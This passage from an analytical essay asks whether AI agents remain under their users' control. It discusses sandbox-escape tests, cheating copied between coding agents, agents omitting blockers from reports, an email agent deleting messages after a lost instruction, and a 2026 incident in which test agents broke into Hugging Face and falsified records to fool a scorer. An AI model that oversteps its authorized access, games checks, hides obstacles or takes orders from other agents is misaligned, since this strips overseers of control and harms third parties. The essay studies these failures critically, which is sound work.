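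The argument also assumes that the agent acts only to reach its goal. Developers train models to follow instructions and respect limits as well, and this training can outweigh the benefit of extra access. Omohundro allowed for this when he said that designers could counteract the tendencies.

Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to worry that agents will use means their users haven't authorized, but it doesn't support the idea that agents will replace their users' goals. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that a capable agent would try to keep the goal it has. If they are right, an agent could break into a neighboring company's servers and still be pursuing the 20% cut its user asked for.

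### The sandbox tests

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic measures what its models do when a sandbox has a flaw that lets them reach outside it. According to *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), the test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside that would help it finish. The test therefore creates the situation that instrumental convergence is about, in which an agent has a modest goal and could use a resource that nobody has granted it.

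*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results that Anthropic released in November. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside more often, in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% probably counts only the cases where a model used what it found outside.

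The figures fit the claim that access is a widely useful subgoal, but they aren't strong evidence for a general drive to acquire resources, because a system that tries whatever might solve its current problem would behave the same way. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is more informative. Mythos 5.2 was the more capable model, so the tendency doesn't automatically grow with capability, and training can probably reduce it a lot.

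O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested simple measures that a company can apply when it deploys an agent, and these reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions before they run, and giving the model a way to report a weakness in the sandbox. If describing the rules accounts for much of the improvement, then some of the oversteps happened because the user had left the limits vague. An agent that is not told its limits has to guess them, just as it has to guess which month is the baseline.

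One reason for caution is that models increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior. Mythos 5.2 may stay inside the sandbox partly because it recognizes that it is being tested on whether it will. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate of misuse with clearly less awareness, so awareness is unlikely to explain most of the fall in misuse. However, the awareness figures come from audits of general behavior, and the proportion could be quite different in the sandbox scenarios.

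The result matters to ordinary users as well as to the organizations that Anthropic approves to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best recent experiments on replaced goals involve programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. This resembles altering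 the billing report, because the check passes even though the work is wrong.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round of work. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's submitted code, which was labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were different agents running the same model, so the result does not show that 94% of a group of honest agents changed their behavior.

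The live teams aren't an ideal comparison, since a problem that led one agent to cheat probably made its teammates more likely to cheat too. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the record. Including an accepted cheat in it raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for an older model, gpt-4.1. Seeing an accepted cheat has a large effect, but for gpt-5.6-luna the planted record suggests a smaller one than the live teams' 4% and 94%.

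The 44% seems to be due largely to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Four of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record but not the sentence.

The agents had replaced the goal. Their instructions were to solve the problem, with a statement of what counts as accepted, and they took acceptance to be the goal. One could call this making a vague goal precise, but code that gives a wrong answer on purpose doesn't solve the problem, so this reading fails Richardson's condition. The user had also ruled it out in writing. There was no sign that the agents wanted something for themselves. In their written reasoning, they often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying.

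Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents may take a method from the record as well as permission, because the cheat was the only code they had seen pass. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat worked well when nobody had labeled the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated despite the warning when the cheat had been accepted.

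In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The replaced goal seems to have persisted mainly in the text of the conversation, as one would expect from agents whose weights don't change, so starting a new run removes most of the effect.

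Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since another team found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### How the three views explain the numbers

On the tool view, these are defects, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is an example of a manufacturer fixing one. The low rate of serious incidents among 481 million transcripts also fits this view. But the sandbox in these scenarios was deliberately weak, so the fall to 3.1% came mainly from a change in the model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped to rely mostly on limits outside it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's deployment measures are closer to what they had in mind, and the 96% reduction is good evidence for that approach. Defenders of the tool view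 also have to admit that an agent that cheats on a test isn't pursuing its user's goal at that moment, even though the user gave it its goal.

People who hold the control-shift view can reply that the user did nothing to cause the improvement. Someone who typed the same request and left the same hole in the sandbox would have faced a very different risk with Mythos 5 than with Mythos 5.2, and could hardly have known this in advance. Small rates also add up over long runs. If an agent misused 3.1% of its opportunities, each independently of the others, it would have about a 50% chance of misusing at least one in 22. This is only an illustration, because real runs probably offer fewer opportunities than a test designed to be tempting, and an agent that resists once may well resist again.

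Vaid's results support the control-shift view more directly. The user's rule against cheating stayed the same, but a label in a shared file largely determined whether agents followed it. The user had stated the goal and the limit clearly and still didn't control which goal the agents pursued. Somebody did control the label, however. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, a decision for whoever builds the scaffold.

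The delegate view fits Vaid's experiments best, because people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. A manager who pays bonuses based on a faulty measure should expect staff to learn to satisfy that measure. The sandbox results are harder to fit into this view. An employer learns over years which employees to trust, but a company that moves from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in effect replaces its whole staff at once, and what it learned about the old model may no longer apply. In this case the new model was much better, but the next one might not be.

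A delegate can also have more than one boss. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than other recent Claude models, in some circumstances, to follow standing instructions to assert things it knows are false. If a business that resells the cloud-bill agent told it to exaggerate savings, the agent would be obeying instructions when it misled the company head using it. The exaggerated report would serve a human goal, but not the user's. A user who judges the agent by its results would have trouble noticing the deception, since the report may be the only result they look at.

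## Whether users can steer and stop a long run

A user who doubts the agent's report needs another way to find out what the agent did, preferably while there is still time to act. People who call an agent a tool because its user can steer and stop it are making a practical claim that may not be true of every run.

To control an agent, a user has to know what it is doing, in terms they understand well enough to judge its actions. They also have to be able to redirect it, so that a new instruction changes what it does next, and to stop it before it does harm.

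To stop an agent in time, the user has to notice a problem, decide what to do and get a stop command through before the agent does the damage. Suppose the head of the company checks the cloud-bill agent's log once an hour. If the agent permanently deletes a backup within seconds of choosing to, an off switch won't save that backup. If the cloud provider keeps deleted backups for a week, checking once an hour leaves plenty of time to restore one. So the same person can control one action and not another in the same run. A user can also meet one condition without the others. Knight Capital's staff, for example, were free to switch off their trading system but didn't know soon enough what was wrong with it.

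### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but has too little information and too few options to control anything.

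Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

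The cloud-bill agent could be right for the wrong reason in the same way. Suppose it has deleted ten backups and none of them mattered. It may have checked their contents, or it may delete anything more than a year old, and this company happened to have nothing valuable of that age. Only an agent that checked the contents would have kept a customer's old records. Good results are therefore weak evidence of tracking unless the agent has faced cases where the two methods would lead to different decisions.

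Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects. The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that one person must have both kinds of understanding. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition. An agent's developer may likewise know how often the model oversteps in tests but never have heard of the company using it, while the head of that company expects to be blamed but doesn't know how the agent chooses backups.

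Meaningful human control is broader than user control because the person whose reasons the system tracks doesn't have to be the user. A driverless car that obeys traffic laws can be under meaningful human control even though its impatient passenger can't make it speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that a person can be in control without being near the action in space or time. That supports the view that agents are tools, since someone who sets up a job well and goes home may still control it. But showing that someone controls an agent doesn't show that its user does.

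Their discussion of pilots is more directly useful to users. Before a flight, a pilot should check whether the plane's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If they skip the check and the systems then lock them out, they are responsible because they skipped it. Designers have a duty to make the check reasonably easy. For someone about to start a long run, the equivalent is checking whether the stop command works.

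### How small risks add up

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a run, and at each step there is a 0.1% chance that it does something the user wouldn't want. If the steps are independent, the chance that it does nothing unwanted in the whole run is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one unwanted act is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

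If a reviewer catches 80% of unwanted acts in time, the chance that one gets through falls to 0.02% per step, and to 1 − 0.9998^1000, or about 18%, over a run of 1,000 steps. In general, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*, where *n* is the number of steps, *p* is the chance of an unwanted act at each step, and *r* is the share the reviewer catches. The table shows how this chance changes with the length of the run.

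| Steps in the run | No review | Review catches 80% | Review catches 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 10% |

A reviewer who is good enough for a short run can be nearly useless for a long one. If a run becomes ten times as long, the reviewer has to read ten times as much and let through a tenth of the previous share of unwanted acts to keep the risk the same.

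Real steps are unlikely to be independent, however. An agent that misreads the request at the start may act on that misreading for the rest of the run. Suppose that one run in a hundred begins with such a mistake and contains 100 unwanted acts, while the other 99 contain none. The average is still one unwanted act per 1,000 steps, but the chance that a given run contains any falls from 63% to 1%. The user will have trouble less often, but it will be much worse. Stopping early is also worth more, because it prevents most of the damage. The reviewer's mistakes can cluster too. A reviewer who misses a fifth of bad decisions overall may miss nearly all of the ones about databases if they don't understand databases.

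The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches an act before it has any effect. If the reviewer reads the log the next morning, someone can still enlarge a machine that the agent made too small, but no one can recover a lost backup or take back an email that a customer has read. If one unwanted act in ten is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible unwanted act in 1,000 steps is about 10%, even if the reviewer finds every one the next morning.

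### How large the jobs have become

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the size of the jobs that agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an agent the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR measured GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

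Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

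A time horizon measures how hard a task is, though many readers mistake it for how long an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This speed makes supervision harder. An agent working five times as fast as a person finishes a 40-hour job in eight hours, so a user who wants to follow along has one working day to judge a week's worth of decisions. If 40 hours is the agent's 50% time horizon, the figure METR usually reports, the agent will also fail about half the jobs of that size, and the user has to find out which ones failed.

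ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human completion times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between people. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

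METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work: they have clear instructions, and a program can check most of the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Most users probably can't yet hand over a week of messy work and expect the agent to finish it.

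The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the first condition of user control because agents are weakest at the work that is hardest for users to check. A program can confirm that the cloud bill fell by 20%, but a person has to decide whether the company gave up too much to save that money.

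### What people do while the agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how closely people watch agents. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents that run on Anthropic's models. The company measured roughly how long runs lasted by timing how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half the runs lasted less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

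People approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise by intervening when something needs correcting instead of approving each step.

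That is plausible, and it's the best evidence here that users can steer an agent without approving everything. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad decisions users missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code before they release it. Checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing the work.

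Some stops come from the agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions let users redirect a run they weren't watching, but that control depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and Anthropic says Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Among the other agents, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to record human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The data also end in early 2026, when agents were doing much smaller jobs than they do now.

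Approving every action is a poor alternative because, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, people start to approve without checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* emphasizes that users approve 93% of requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were bad. But the rarity of bad requests also explains the fatigue, because a person who has approved several hundred harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully.

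### Obstacles that agents leave out

A user who doesn't watch the run has to rely on the agent's account of it, which may leave out problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception".

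Suppose the cloud-bill agent can't open the usage figures for the company's European servers, and reports a 21% saving without mentioning that those figures are missing. Every statement in the report could be true, but the head of the company would still believe that the agent had looked at the whole account, and would see no reason to send it back. The user lacks the information they needed to redirect the agent, whether it was deceiving them or had just learned to write tidy reports. The scaffold's log includes the failed request, but people rely on the report to avoid going through the log.

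OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging, because adding a few sentences of text is much less work than retraining a model. But the instructions are part of the scaffold, so someone who runs the same model in a different scaffold may lack them without knowing it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

An agent can also lose instructions during a run. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, wrote on X that she had lost control of an agent she was using to sort her email. The agent was OpenClaw, free software that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. This account is based on her posts and screenshots.

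Yue told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It had followed this arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the text of the run grew too long for the model to take in at once. The scaffold then replaced the earlier part of the text with a summary, a step called compaction. This dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing out the inbox. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

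Yue met the first condition because she knew almost at once what was happening. But she couldn't redirect the agent, and she could stop it only after it had done some of the damage, even though she owned the machine, had the right to switch it off, and studies AI safety professionally.

The case also shows how steps can fail together, because once the agent lost one sentence, every deletion that followed was unwanted. Yue could learn little about this risk from the agent's weeks of good behavior on the test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, she could not see whether the agent was tracking her wishes or only a sentence that was still in its context.

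This is only one case, and a better setup would probably have prevented it. When the scaffold passes a user's "stop" to the model as more text, the run ends only if the model reads the message and complies. The scaffold could instead carry out the stop command itself, without relying on the model. The agent also didn't need permission to delete, because its job was to suggest deletions.

### Limits in place of supervision

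People who consider these agents tools can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that permissions, budgets, sandboxes and a preference for reversible actions can let users keep control without watching every step.

Limits on what an agent can do are more reliable over a long run than review of each step. A reviewer lowers the chance of an unwanted act at each step, but unless the reviewer is perfect, one will eventually get through if the run is long enough. If the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, the chance that it deletes one through that account is still zero after 10,000 steps. A cap on steps shortens the run, and a cap on spending limits what any mistake can cost. If the agent works in a sandboxed copy of the cloud account, a reviewer can read the log the next morning and catch mistakes before they affect the real account. Reversible actions also allow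 time to correct mistakes. If the provider keeps deleted backups for a week, the user has a week to notice the deletion.

Limits like these also make approval more practical, because users can reserve it for the few actions that need it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as emailing a customer, were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones, few enough for a person to review properly. A job that involves deleting things would have more, and someone has to tell the scaffold which actions count as irreversible. Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, and thinks regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't share that interest, reached much the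 same view.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also allows for this approach. They suggest that engineers could keep a driverless car under control, even if it can't deal safely with cyclists, by giving it separate lanes where it would never meet any. A sandbox can similarly keep software away from situations it can't handle safely.

The main drawback is the work involved. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Its auto mode is a compromise that replaces many of the approvals with automatic checks. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks this is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases. If the checks missed the same share of unwanted acts in the 1,000-step example, the chance of at least one getting through would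 be about 10%. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. The agent then responds to redirection, but from the attacker. Tight permissions limit what the attacker can make it do.

Limits mostly protect the third condition, stopping before harm, and do much less for the first two. The cloud-bill agent could stay within every permission and budget and still reach its 20% target by making the website slower than the head of the company would have liked. The head may find out only when customers complain, but can then reverse the change in a few minutes. For a job like this, that is probably enough control to call the agent a tool in the sense that its user can steer and stop it. This kind of control works less well for Chan and colleagues' literature review, because no permission setting covers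 which papers the agent treats as relevant, and the user may never learn what it left out.

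## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of the three views

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards against hacking to measure everything the models could do. The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet, but hundreds of them took part in breaking out of it and into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues had warned against fully autonomous agents a year earlier.

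Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to 13, according to its timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents took passwords and some internal data, and read five customer datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

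In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but it didn't know whose. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

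The case differs from the cloud-bill run in two important ways. The users were the developer's own staff, so one company had both user and developer control. The models' weights also weren't public. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, though with more safeguards.

### Why the agents broke in

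OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found a somewhat different main motive. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Each ExploitGym task names a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string of text that proves it got in. Within hours of finding a way to communicate, the agents worked out how to produce the string for any task without using the weakness. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't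 check the record, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so OpenAI's first account was partly right. But the transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, although they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

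In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed the behavior to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Models had tried 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks many times and never solved them. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in.

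OpenAI also found causes in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training process rewarded it. This kind of cheating and attempts to get around the environment's limits both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official channel, and thinks this made them more likely to create unofficial ones.

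Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. OpenAI describes a slightly worse problem, in which its training had sometimes rewarded models for doing this.

### Whose goal the agents pursued

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thinks the agents did what OpenAI wanted. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, the agents used outrageous methods but were still tools in the sense that their goal came from outside.

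But Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the named weakness, and said that it would fail if it used any other. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The agents' reasoning supports his view. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

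So nobody had authorized the break-in, and it served a goal that the agents had already substituted for OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, and fooling the scorer doesn't show that. An agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments.

Some agents then gave up the substitute goal as well. They ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn how to cheat. Many had little to lose because they had concluded the scorer would fail them anyway. One that still had a very large budget of working time hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to. An agent that deliberately ends its own run to help others isn't pursuing its assigned goal, even in a distorted form.

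The agents also took orders from one another. A single agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and when Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Nobody at OpenAI had authorized that agent to manage anything, but Wijk and colleagues say the others may have treated its messages as genuine instructions. The delegate view describes this better than the tool view does, because managers face the same problem when staff take instructions from a forceful colleague.

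The case shows that an agent can receive its goal from a user and then spend days pursuing something else, but not that the agents had goals of their own in any deeper sense. Their interest in passing the test seems to have come from the test itself and from earlier rewards, and their readiness to help one another probably came from training in teamwork. OpenAI was both user and developer, so the assigned goal and the trained habits came from the same company, which wouldn't be true of the cloud-bill run.

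Many commentators framed the question of goals as whether the agents had "gone rogue". Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, said they hadn't, since they didn't develop an agenda of their own. Haggstrom replies in *Going rogue* that this is misleading even if it is true. In the classic thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, the AI also keeps its original goal, but it still harms people. Buckley and Haggstrom both accept that the agents kept the goal OpenAI gave them, which is true only if that goal was to get a good score.

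The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He asks whether such a system would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been easier, and whether it would cover its tracks, harm a researcher who was about to discover it, or resist being turned off to achieve its goal. The August reports, which came out after he wrote, answer some of these questions. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but it consulted the other agents first and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. That is only one case, and the same agents carried on with the break-in. Agents also worked hard to falsify records of their actions, nearly always to fool the scorer and only rarely to fool people. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done anything more harmful.

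Alexander also reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that is truly rogue, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By this standard the agents were misbehaving but not truly rogue. They acted on other organizations' computers and got around some automated security checks, but the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

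### Whether OpenAI could steer and stop the agents

OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. The table combines dates from OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 27 | Agents in an earlier run of the test exchanged messages and probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to the test and let the run continue |
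| July 4–7 | Their activity knocked out an internal service, which they had taken over | Staff took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and restarted testing |
| July 8–10 | New agents set up another message board and reached the internet | OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 11–12 | About 700 agents joined the attack, and many then stopped at once for unknown reasons | OpenAI still didn't know |
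| July 13 | The remaining agents lost their access | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 17 | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to the connection, and it stopped the tests |

OpenAI met none of the three conditions for user control in time. It didn't know what the agents were doing, so it couldn't redirect them, and it stopped the tests a week after Hugging Face had ended the break-in. The agents gained administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one of its machines, so someone who checked on them once a day could easily have missed the whole process.

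The June decision is the most instructive part because staff had the information and the power to stop the run but judged that they didn't need to. They had seen the message board, although OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp its significance. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), engineering professor Daniel Alabi says OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. He thinks people should reassess whether a long run should continue whenever the agent gains a new ability. Stephen Casper, who teaches at Harvard, told Scientific American that OpenAI should already have been monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions. Each request the agents made might have looked harmless on its own.

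The break-in also weakens the case for relying on limits, because an agent that is good at hacking may find a way around them. The chance that a limit fails grows with the number of attempts. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a given hole in a sandbox, and a company runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the message board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others.

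Defenders of the tool view can reply that OpenAI removed protections that ordinary users have. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and scaffold from its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they fit Kapoor and Narayanan's judgment that known methods would have prevented the incident.

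If a tool is something its user can steer and stop, the agents in these runs were not tools. That doesn't show whether the cloud-bill agent is one, because its user has more safeguards and a less dangerous task but lacks OpenAI's engineers and network alerts. Developer control did help in the end, since OpenAI deactivated the research model and locked its weights away, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

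### Who was responsible

Several critics object to any account that makes the agents the main actors. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the pressure off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, attributes the break-in to a failure of governance. She argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices and now benefits from a story that makes its models look powerful.

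The computer scientist Cal Newport emphasizes that the scaffold carried out the model's plans, and says OpenAI was sloppy to let it do so without enough restrictions. He cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Newport wrote before the August reports, and his description of a scaffold dutifully carrying out a quirky plan doesn't fit them very well. Hundreds of agents improvised over several days, choosing their next actions based on what they and other agents had found. But he is right that people build scaffolds and can restrict them.

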